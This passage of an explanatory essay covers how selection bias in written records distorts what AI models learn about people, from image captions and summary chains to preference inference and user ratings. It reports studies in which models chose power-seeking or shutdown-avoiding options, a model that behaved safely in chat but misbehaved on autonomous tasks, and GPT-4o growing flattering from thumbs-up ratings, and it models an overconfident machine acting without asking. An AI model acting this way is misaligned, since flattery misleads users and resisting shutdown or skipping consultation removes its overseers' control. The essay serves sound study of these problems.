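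The researchers then tested programs on choosing the right description of a picture. OpenCLIP, which learns from this collection to match pictures with captions, scored between 26% and 31% on positions, where guessing would score 25%. On before and after, it scored between 52% and 59%, where guessing would score 50%. With "not", it scored only 12% to 13%, about half what guessing would score, because it ignored the word and treated a caption saying that a car was not red as if it described a red car. It did much better at counting, which was the most common of the four in its captions.

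Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP with different sizes and amounts of training to see whether scale would help. Larger scale made no difference to how the models handled positions or before and after, and it barely helped with "not". It improved counting, but so slowly that reaching human performance would require several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered scores on three of the four tests and raised them slightly on the fourth.

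The evidence that scale doesn't help is weaker for programs that write answers instead of matching captions. When one such program, LLaVA-1.5, roughly doubled in size, its score on positions rose from 38% to 62%, though its other scores changed little. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on positions. The best of them scored only 65% with "not", though newer models may well do better. The developers of the 2024 models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the high scores on positions came from scale or better captions.

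In the most useful experiment, Kamath and colleagues had paid annotators describe the same 100 photographs under one of four sets of instructions about what to mention. Three sets came from existing collections. COCO's asked for nothing specific, while LLaVA's and PixMo's asked for counts and positions. The researchers wrote the fourth set to ask for all four kinds of information.

| Instructions | Positions | Counts | What isn't there | Before or after |
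|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| Researchers' own | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

People could write about what was missing or what came next, but they seldom did until someone asked, and asking for one kind of information did little to bring out the others. When annotators followed COCO's instructions with a 50-word minimum, they mentioned counts and positions about twice as often, but in 50 captions nobody mentioned what wasn't there or what came before or after.

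Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to train a large model on captions of the new kind. As a partial test, they trained LLaVA further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%. The gain supports the idea that missing descriptions cause some of the failures, but it is small, and the counting examples came from an existing question set rather than captions written to the new instructions.

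Using a language model to write the captions doesn't avoid the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text, with instructions to mention counts and positions. It used words for these more often than COCO's annotators had, but many of its descriptions were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right. About half of the captions with counting words gave a correct count of something in the picture.

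Gaps of this kind probably affect accounts of behaviour too. People rarely write in a letter that nobody quarrelled that day, for the same reason that they rarely mention in a caption what is absent from the picture. Someone collecting text about people would do better to ask villagers to describe their last ten dealings, including those in which nothing went wrong, than to ask them for longer letters.

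### Stories retold by a machine

Models learn from records people have made and also summarise them, which adds another stage of selection. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave an early version of ChatGPT stories from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each story and said it could omit some information. They then had it shorten its own summary, and repeated this step once, or more than once in one experiment.

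When ChatGPT summarized a story about a girl flying to Australia, it kept a larger share of the bad events, such as sitting beside a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. The difference was about 12 percentage points. The summaries also mostly made ambiguous details negative. For example, a man in the story took an old woman's bag, and he could have been helping her or robbing her. In another story, ChatGPT favored a student's affair with a professor over the weather or the student's oversleeping. It kept warnings about a product's dangers more often than other complaints about the product.

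ChatGPT's preferences were similar to people's but not identical. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar had found that people retold gossip no more faithfully than accounts of everyday dealings, but ChatGPT kept more of the gossip than of the everyday dealings. If that is typical, a model summarising the village letters would be more likely to leave out the ladder than a villager retelling them.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the preferences to the training text, which people had filled with negative and social stories. This is plausible, since a model has no evolved interest in threats, but the experiment can't confirm it. Bad events may matter more to a plot, so any sensible summary might keep them. The researchers ran only five chains for each experiment, used one wording of the request, and warned that the results might not apply to later models.

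Later experiments don't all fit a simple preference for bad news. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions other work in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to pass texts along chains of 100 steps. At each step they asked the model to share the important parts with another AI agent. Emotional language became milder, especially language expressing morally charged negative emotion.

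This doesn't directly contradict the ChatGPT result, because a summary can include a beating but omit the writer's anger about it. The requests and stories also differed. But it shows that machine retelling doesn't have to make everything more dramatic. A historian who relied on such summaries might underestimate how angry the villagers were.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked 26 details in an invented news article about a plan to renovate libraries. On average, about nine remained at the end, and most of the others disappeared in the first 20 steps. Names, places and the main sum of money tended to last, while expressions of doubt, quotations and the sources of claims were lost. A villager's "I heard from my cousin, who may be wrong, that he beat his brother" could therefore become a plain statement that he beat his brother. People who read texts that had gone through such chains found them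 more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

### Can a model know more than it usually writes?

The best argument against this concern is that text contains much more than stories. It includes crime surveys, time-use diaries, medical statistics and research on how often strangers help each other. Ordinary remarks also contain evidence of what is normal. A complaint that the milk didn't come, for example, implies that it usually does. A model that learns from all of this could have a good idea of what people typically do and still write about murders when asked for a story, because stories are often about murders. Human novelists also write about murders without believing that they are common.

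This reply also answers part of the argument about identifiability. One reliable survey can provide information that no number of letters could, and a collection of web pages may include that survey. The model then has the difficult task of giving the survey more weight than thousands of letters when someone asks about the village.

The colour experiments support the reply, since the largest models could identify the typical colour even when the most common phrase described an atypical one. Kauf and colleagues found further support when they trained a simple program to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones using only the numbers in a model's internal layers. The program did better than chance even for unlikely events like the boy tutoring the nanny, though it mostly did worse on these than on impossible events. However, finding the information inside a model doesn't prove that the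 model uses it when it writes.

Presuppositions have been harder to use. Shwartz and Choi tried to improve their models' predictions with sentences about unmet expectations, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". This usually made the predictions worse, partly because the models were largely insensitive to "not". Those were small models from 2018 and 2019, so the failure is weak evidence about current ones.

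The reply is weakest for the many everyday acts that nobody counts, such as returning a borrowed ladder. Like most people, a model has only presuppositions and stories as evidence about these acts.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model, on economic choices. Both models tended to go along with what other people had reportedly done, even when told why the behaviour didn't reflect those people's preferences. This resembles selection neglect, because the models still treated the behaviour as evidence of a preference.

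Yechiam and Tarabeih add that scientific papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling, since a model trained on them may copy the biased behaviour they describe. This would be a further effect of selection, because psychologists are more likely to write a paper about people choosing foolishly than about people buying the cheaper of two identical kettles. A model that learned from such papers could therefore overestimate how often people choose foolishly.

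In *Bias Cascade*, Yao (2026) used 30 experiments based on classic studies to compare how models predict people will behave with how the models act when playing people. In one task, a model predicted which way a change in the situation would shift people's behaviour. In the other, several copies of the model acted as the participants, each given only its own part of the situation, and Yao measured the effect on the whole group. An experiment on bystanders, for instance, might vary how many other people were present and count how many participants helped.

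Models could judge the effects accurately and still fail to reproduce them when acting as the participants. They did worse when more causal steps separated the change from the outcome. This could be because each participant made a small error in the same direction, and the errors built up as they do when several people select what to pass on.

The accurate judgements may be less impressive than they look. Textbooks describe the classic studies, so a model could get the direction of an effect right by remembering the published result. It could also know the direction without knowing how often something happens. A stricter test would have the model estimate a base rate that researchers had measured but not yet published, such as how often bystanders intervene in a new set of street-camera footage. Yao's results do show that a model can answer correctly about people and still simulate a crowd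 that behaves differently. Anyone who replaces survey participants with a model therefore has to check its behaviour separately.

### Playing the part of an AI

When a user asks a model to act as an AI assistant, the relevant record is what people have written about AI. People wrote much of it before capable AI systems existed. Novelists had no real rate of AI misbehavior to misrepresent, but they still favored murderous computers over reliable ones because danger makes a better story.

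In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects how a model behaves. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the material about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult decisions. The systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

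The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. The bad action, which they call misaligned, usually offered the AI some advantage, such as more power or avoiding being shut down. The researchers had made artificial documents describing similar situations for only some of the questions.

| Material about AI in the training text | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
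|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. Adding stories of bad behaviour had only a small effect, which didn't carry over. Removing discussion of AI helped, but much less than adding good examples. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues found that, for captions, supplying the missing kind of description worked better than collecting more of the usual kind.

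A model that chose at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% don't show a strong inclination to behave badly. A small model might score near 50% partly because it had no clear tendency either way. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain by chance, but it may partly reflect an ability to recognise the kind of answer a well-behaved AI gives in the documents. Choosing the right answer from two is also easier than behaving well through a long task. The documents were very concentrated, averaging about 2,800 for each question in the first column, whereas real writing about AI is far more varied.

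### What later training changes

After pretraining and before release, developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Most of the experiments on sentences and colours used models that hadn't had this further training, so their results don't directly describe the assistants people use now.

Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same further training. This reduced bad choices in the models that had made them most often, but differences between the models remained. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining also included text about well-behaved AI. Pretraining text can therefore still affect a model's behaviour after later training, at least in models of this size.

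After further training, the model pretrained with extra stories of badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target, but they report that other ways of adding such stories caused a lasting increase in it. The model with good examples got slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples in the later training dealt mainly with harmful requests from users rather than an AI seeking power. Behaviour that is common in the pretraining text is therefore not necessarily common in the finished model.

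Later training can also change a model's behaviour in one setting but not in another. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a model had learned to misbehave. Standard training made it behave safely in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. One would expect this if the model had learned to behave safely only in text that looks like a conversation.

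The same could be true of what a model writes about people. Further training might teach it to answer carefully, with figures, when someone asks how often neighbours harm each other, but leave its stories and simulated villagers much as they were. Testing the model only with direct questions would not reveal this.

Further training can't by itself supply facts that are missing from the original text and unknown to the trainers. If the training text includes a survey of the village, people who rate the model's answers can reward it for using the survey instead of the letters. If nobody has counted returned ladders, the raters can only favour answers that match their own idea of how neighbours behave, which comes partly from the same stories.

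## Inferring preferences from selected evidence

Some researchers hope that machines can learn from written records what people want, as well as what they do. In the recorded talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that machines will read everything people have ever written. He said that most of it is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it", and cited this mass of data as a reason for optimism. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he makes the same point about films, but refers more mildly to other people "reacting".

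Russell wants machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from people's choices. Such a machine would let someone switch it off, because the attempt would be evidence that it was doing something unwanted. It would also infer preferences from the behaviour it read about rather than copy that behaviour. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the machine should learn that he cares about their schooling and help him pay for it honestly.

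In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell said that machines could start with a general idea of human preferences from books and novels, then refine it for each person they deal with, for example when they learn that someone is vegan. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists much broader evidence, including inaction, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures.

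He also accepts that the written record is biased. After the 2017 talk, he said that books discuss only kings, princes and elite white men, and that a machine would understand this. But a machine would need to know the size and direction of the bias before it could correct for it.

### How selection looks like a preference

Reward inference means estimating what someone wants from their choices, judgements or statements. People do it all the time. In the interview, Russell gives the example of someone who takes money from a cash machine. An onlooker would assume that this person wants cash, but would reconsider after noticing a camera crew filming the scene.

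Programs that infer preferences from choices usually assume that people tend to choose what they value most, but not every time. In the standard model, the probability that someone chooses act a is proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is how much they value the act and β is how consistently they choose what they value. They choose at random when β is 0, and almost always choose the option they value most when β is very large. When β is 1, they choose an act about 2.7 times as often as another whose Q is lower by 1.

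Now suppose that a choice of act a gets into the data at rate r(a). Its share of the data is then proportional to

r(a) × exp(βQ(a)) = exp(β × [Q(a) + log r(a) / β])

where log is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side has the same form as the original model, with a different value in place of Q(a). A learner who ignores selection will therefore infer

inferred value = Q(a) + log r(a) / β

apart from a constant that is the same for every act and so doesn't affect comparisons.

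Suppose someone values two acts equally and does each of them 100 times, but the record includes 50 instances of one and 5 of the other. If β is 1, the learner will infer a gap in value of log 10, or about 2.3. If β is 0.5, the inferred gap is 4.6, because a lower β means people choose less consistently, so it takes a larger difference in value to explain the same data.

In the village, 960 dealings were decent and 40 were wrongs. If each was a choice between the two and β is 1, the villagers valued decency more than wronging someone by log 24, or about 3.2. The letters describe 12 decent dealings and 8 wrongs, which imply a gap of only 0.4, so the learner would infer only a slight preference for decency. If wrongs had been more than 24 times as likely as decent dealings to get into a letter, instead of 16 times, he would have concluded that the villagers preferred wronging each other.

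As with base rates, more letters wouldn't help the learner, who needs outside evidence about the recording rates.

### Songs people chose to rate

To measure this kind of error, researchers need people's opinions of things they didn't choose to judge. They had an opportunity to collect these through LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate the song that was playing on a five-point scale, and their ratings influenced what their station played. Someone who disliked jazz could therefore end up hearing little of it and have few chances to give it a low rating.

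*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes a three-week study on LaunchCast in 2006 that collected ratings of randomly picked songs. In 2009, Marlin and Zemel found that these songs had much lower ratings than songs that listeners had chosen to rate. A program that learned only from the chosen songs would overestimate how much people like music they haven't rated.

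The study selected songs at random, but listeners chose to join by clicking on a link. Of the 35,786 who contributed, the main analysis used 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings on the service. It therefore still left out people who never rated anything, and their tastes may have been different.

According to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), the main part of the data that Yahoo released to researchers has about 300,000 ratings of 1,000 songs by 15,400 users, roughly 2% of all possible ratings. Across the whole dataset, about 36% of users rated the most-rated song and 0.4% rated the least-rated, a more than 80-fold difference. Some of this must come from how often Yahoo's stations played each song, so a program that treated the number of ratings as a sign of popularity would partly measure what Yahoo had broadcast.

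One remedy is the kind of weighting that corrected the count of village letters. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel and colleagues (2016) used it to train programs that predict people's ratings. They compared recommending something to giving a patient a treatment. If patients choose their own treatments, a doctor can't judge a drug fairly by looking only at those who took it, and ratings have the same problem when people choose what to rate. They report that their method substantially outperformed methods that ignored selection, as well as earlier ones that tried to model the ratings and the pattern of missing ratings together.

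An analyst can set the weights by comparing ratings of chosen songs with ratings of random songs. Suppose five-star ratings make up 20% of the ratings of chosen songs but 5% of those of random songs. Five-star ratings are then four times as common in the chosen data as in the random data, and the analyst can reduce their weight accordingly. Without the random songs, he would have to guess. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes checking the weights for this kind of selection as an unsolved problem. It adds that most methods correct one or two biases, although several usually occur together.

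Written accounts of behaviour seldom come with anything like the random songs. The closest equivalent would be experience sampling.

### Asking strangers who was wrong

Researchers have also collected people's moral judgements, which are more direct evidence of what they value. *Scruples* (2020) is a dataset of 32,766 real-life anecdotes posted on a Reddit forum between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 judgements by other users. In each anecdote, the poster describes something they did or are considering, and asks whether it breaks a norm.

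*Scruples* points out that studying norms requires representative source material. These anecdotes represent the questions people ask on the forum, but they are unlikely to represent everyday life. People ask when they are unsure or when someone has objected, so the woman who returned the ladder would have no reason to ask strangers whether she had done wrong. The man who beat his brother wouldn't ask either if he was sure he was right or sure he was wrong.

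Readers may still judge a particular quarrel just as most people would if they heard the same story. Errors arise when a program generalises from these quarrels to all acts of the same kind.

Suppose 1,000 people miss a relative's wedding, and 950 of them have an excuse that everyone would accept. Only 2 of the people with such an excuse ask the forum about it, compared with 20 of the 50 without one. If readers judge every case correctly, they will blame 20 of the 22 people who ask, or 91%, although only 5% of those who missed a wedding deserve blame. A program that learned only from the act would predict that missing a wedding is nearly always wrong. One that was also trained on the excuses might avoid this mistake. *Scruples* links 94.4% of its anecdotes to a particular action, so a researcher could easily train a program on the actions alone.

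The judgements are also a selected sample, because they come only from people who replied, but the scores are meant to estimate the probability that a member of the community holds a given view. The average anecdote has about 19 judgements and the median has eight, so some anecdotes attracted far more attention than most. If six of eight people blame the writer, the share of the community that would blame him could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%, even if those eight were a random sample.

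The dataset is therefore better evidence about how people judge disputes than about what matters most to them. Some of the things people value most, such as not being attacked in the street, would rarely appear because nobody needs to ask about them.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Chatbot users can often mark an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, but they don't have to do either. Suppose a company shows users 10,000 flattering answers and 10,000 candid ones, and gets these ratings:

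| Type of answer | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 150 | 50 | 9,800 |
| Candid | 120 | 80 | 9,800 |

Two explanations would produce the same table. In the first, users liked 75% of the flattering answers and 60% of the candid ones, and rated 2% of the answers whether they liked them or not. In the second, users liked 60% of each type. They rated 2% of the candid answers whether they liked them or not, but rated 2.5% of the flattering answers they liked and only 1.25% of those they disliked.

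If the company trained its model on these ratings, the model would become more flattering in either case, but users would prefer the result only in the first. As with the kettle reviews, the company would need ratings from a random sample to find out which explanation was right.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. The following month, OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It said such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that adding them, along with other changes, had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

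That account is good evidence that ratings can push a model towards flattery, but it doesn't show that selection was responsible, because it doesn't compare the users who gave ratings with those who didn't. A simpler explanation is that many who gave ratings liked being agreed with. OpenAI also said that the few users who tried the model before its release had seemed to like it, which fits that explanation.

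People may also like an answer that is bad for them. A man might enjoy hearing that his business plan is brilliant, but wish a year later that the chatbot had told him it would fail. Even if every user rated every answer immediately, so that there was no selection, the ratings would still favour the flattering answer.

### What a complete record leaves open

Someone with a complete record of a person's acts could still misjudge what that person wanted, because the acts alone don't show what else he could have done. Suppose a man likes white and brown bread equally, but the village shop has brown bread on only 10 days out of 100. He buys brown on five of those days and white on the other 95. A learner who sees every purchase but assumes both breads were always on sale will infer a preference for white of log 19, or about 2.9, when β is 1.

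Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their model, a person chooses from one set of options while a robot assumes the person chose from another. They found that some mismatches were particularly damaging, but under certain conditions the expected regret was zero, meaning that the robot's mistake about the options made the person no worse off on average. In the shop, for example, it might not matter if the learner didn't know about a stale loaf that nobody would have bought.

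They suggest that a robot could look for choices that make little sense given the options it has assumed, and ask the person what the options really were. The man's purchases would give the robot no reason to ask, however, because they look exactly like those of someone who prefers white bread. The experiments also mostly used sets of options drawn at random, whereas shops tend to run out of the most popular bread first. Late shoppers then have to buy their second choice, which makes it look more popular than it is.

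A learner that has data on both the acts and the options still has to determine how well people's choices reflect what they want. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational might infer that he wanted to lose. To avoid this error, a machine needs some information about how people make mistakes, which it can't get from their behaviour alone.

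Observation can't reveal both how rational someone is and what they prefer unless the observer makes normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) summarises the result in these terms.

In the standard model, a person's choices depend only on β multiplied by Q. A man with a β of 1 who values honesty 3 units more than dishonesty will therefore behave exactly like a man with a β of −1 who values dishonesty 3 units more than honesty. The second man tends to choose whatever he likes less. That description is absurd, but no record of his choices could rule it out. As the paper's title indicates, choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to solve the problem. In this example, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

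People work out what others want all the time, which is an obvious objection to the claim that behaviour alone doesn't settle what someone wants. *Is my result wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a strong version of this objection: one person can estimate what another wants just by watching, the other person often agrees, and the estimate helps to predict what they do next. The post replies that humans have something like an "empathy module", which estimates other people's preferences, and use the results to predict behaviour. Two people whose modules make similar assumptions can agree about what one of them wants, even though the behaviour alone didn't settle it.

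Programmers could try to give a machine the same assumptions, for example that chess players usually want to win. These would help it interpret the recorded acts, but they wouldn't show how many decent dealings the villagers had left out of their letters.

### What complaints reveal

A defender of Russell's proposal could say that the selection formula overlooks what can be learned from people "getting upset", because it describes a learner who looks only at what people did. If a letter says that a man beat his brother and the whole street was disgusted, no sensible reader will conclude that the villagers approve of beatings, however many such letters there are. Complaints may even be the best evidence of what people value, since a single angry letter shows that somebody objects to beatings, and nobody writes letters about the days when they weren't beaten.

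This reply greatly weakens the fear that a machine would learn to approve of crime because people write about it so much. A reader can tell from a complaint that someone objects to an act, even if the reader doesn't know how common the act is.

It is harder to learn how much they object. Suppose the milk comes late 100 times a year and villagers send 20 complaints about it. Someone pollutes the well once, and they send five. A machine that only counted complaints would rate late milk as four times as important as a polluted well. Per occasion, the well produced 25 times as many complaints as the milk, but calculating that requires data on how often each thing happened. The angrier wording of the letters about the well might help, though some people write angrily about everything.

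Complaints also provide more evidence of drawbacks than of benefits. If 30 letters object to the noise of a mill and none mentions the flour, because everyone takes it for granted, a machine that relied on the letters might recommend closing the mill.

A complaint shows what the person complaining wants. One man may write to the newspaper about a noisy dance while the 40 people who enjoyed it write nothing. A servant may not dare to complain about an employer who freely complains about her. Russell wants machines to weigh everyone's preferences, which he considers probably the hardest part of the problem for an AI researcher. It is even harder if the record includes one person's objections but omits another's.

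### The ladder in the shed

Some evidence of how people ordinarily behave doesn't depend on anyone writing it down. Shah and colleagues argued in 2019 that a robot can learn what people prefer from the state of the world when it arrives, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over. Russell cites this work for the idea that a robot should generally avoid changing things when it doesn't know how much people value them.

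The evidence can be strong. Suppose a man has lent out his ladder 20 times and it is hanging in his shed. If borrowers kept what they borrowed 4% of the time, the chance that the ladder would still be there is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. If they kept it 40% of the time, the chance would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Seeing this one ladder would be enough to make a reader of the village letters doubt that borrowers wrong lenders in 40% of cases, even though nobody had written about its return.

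The calculation depends on facts that the shed doesn't show. The reader has to know that the man lent the ladder about 20 times, that it isn't a replacement for one somebody kept, and how this shed was chosen. If 100 villagers each lent a ladder 20 times and borrowers kept 4% of them, about 44 villagers would still have their original ladder. Someone who visited only sheds that contained a ladder would never see the other 56 sheds, and would conclude that borrowers always returned ladders. Broken vases pose a similar problem, because people sweep them up.

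Many things that people care about leave no lasting physical trace. A tidy room is evidence that someone wanted it tidy, but it does not show whether the person who tidied it did so willingly, or whether the people in it were kind to each other. The physical state of the world is therefore most useful for learning about care that keeps objects in place or in good condition, and much less useful for learning how people speak to one another.

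### More certain without being more correct

Much of the safety in Russell's proposal comes from the machine's uncertainty, because a machine that isn't sure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them stop it. When the interviewer asked after his talk whether a machine might lose this uncertainty as it learned, Russell answered, "It'll only become more certain as it becomes more correct." That would be true if the machine interpreted its evidence correctly, which he said designers would ensure. But a machine that didn't account for how its evidence was selected could become more certain without becoming more correct, just as Meng's 2.3 million poll answers would produce a tiny margin of error around the wrong result.

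Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth 1 to a person who wants it and −1 to a person who doesn't. If the machine estimates a 60% chance that the person wants it, acting without asking is worth 0.2 on average (0.6 − 0.4). Asking first is worth 0.6, because the person will stop the machine if they don't want the action. If reading many unrepresentative stories raises the estimate to 99%, the two values become 0.98 and 0.99. Asking then seems to gain only 0.01, so the machine will act without asking if asking takes even a little of the person's time. If the true chance is still 60%, the action will be unwanted four times out of ten.

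In *If We Succeed*, Russell says that a machine of this kind can be shown never to make people worse off on average, under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs, including how biased they are. If designers get those beliefs from books, they need to know whether the books' bias is small enough for the proof to apply.

His suggestion that machines refine their beliefs about each person could correct much of the bias. Suppose the village letters lead the machine to estimate the odds that the woman would wrong a neighbour at 16 times their true value. If it halved those odds each time she returned something she had borrowed, four returns would cancel the error. It would take longer if the machine had treated thousands of letters as a random sample and become very confident in its estimate.

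Those later observations also have to be less selected than the letters. A household robot whose owner speaks to it only when something goes wrong would learn much more about what annoys him than about what he is happy with. It could instead ask him at random moments, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* notes that people don't always report their preferences honestly and that a question's wording can influence the answer. The robot would do better to compare what he says with what he does, including on days when he has no complaints.
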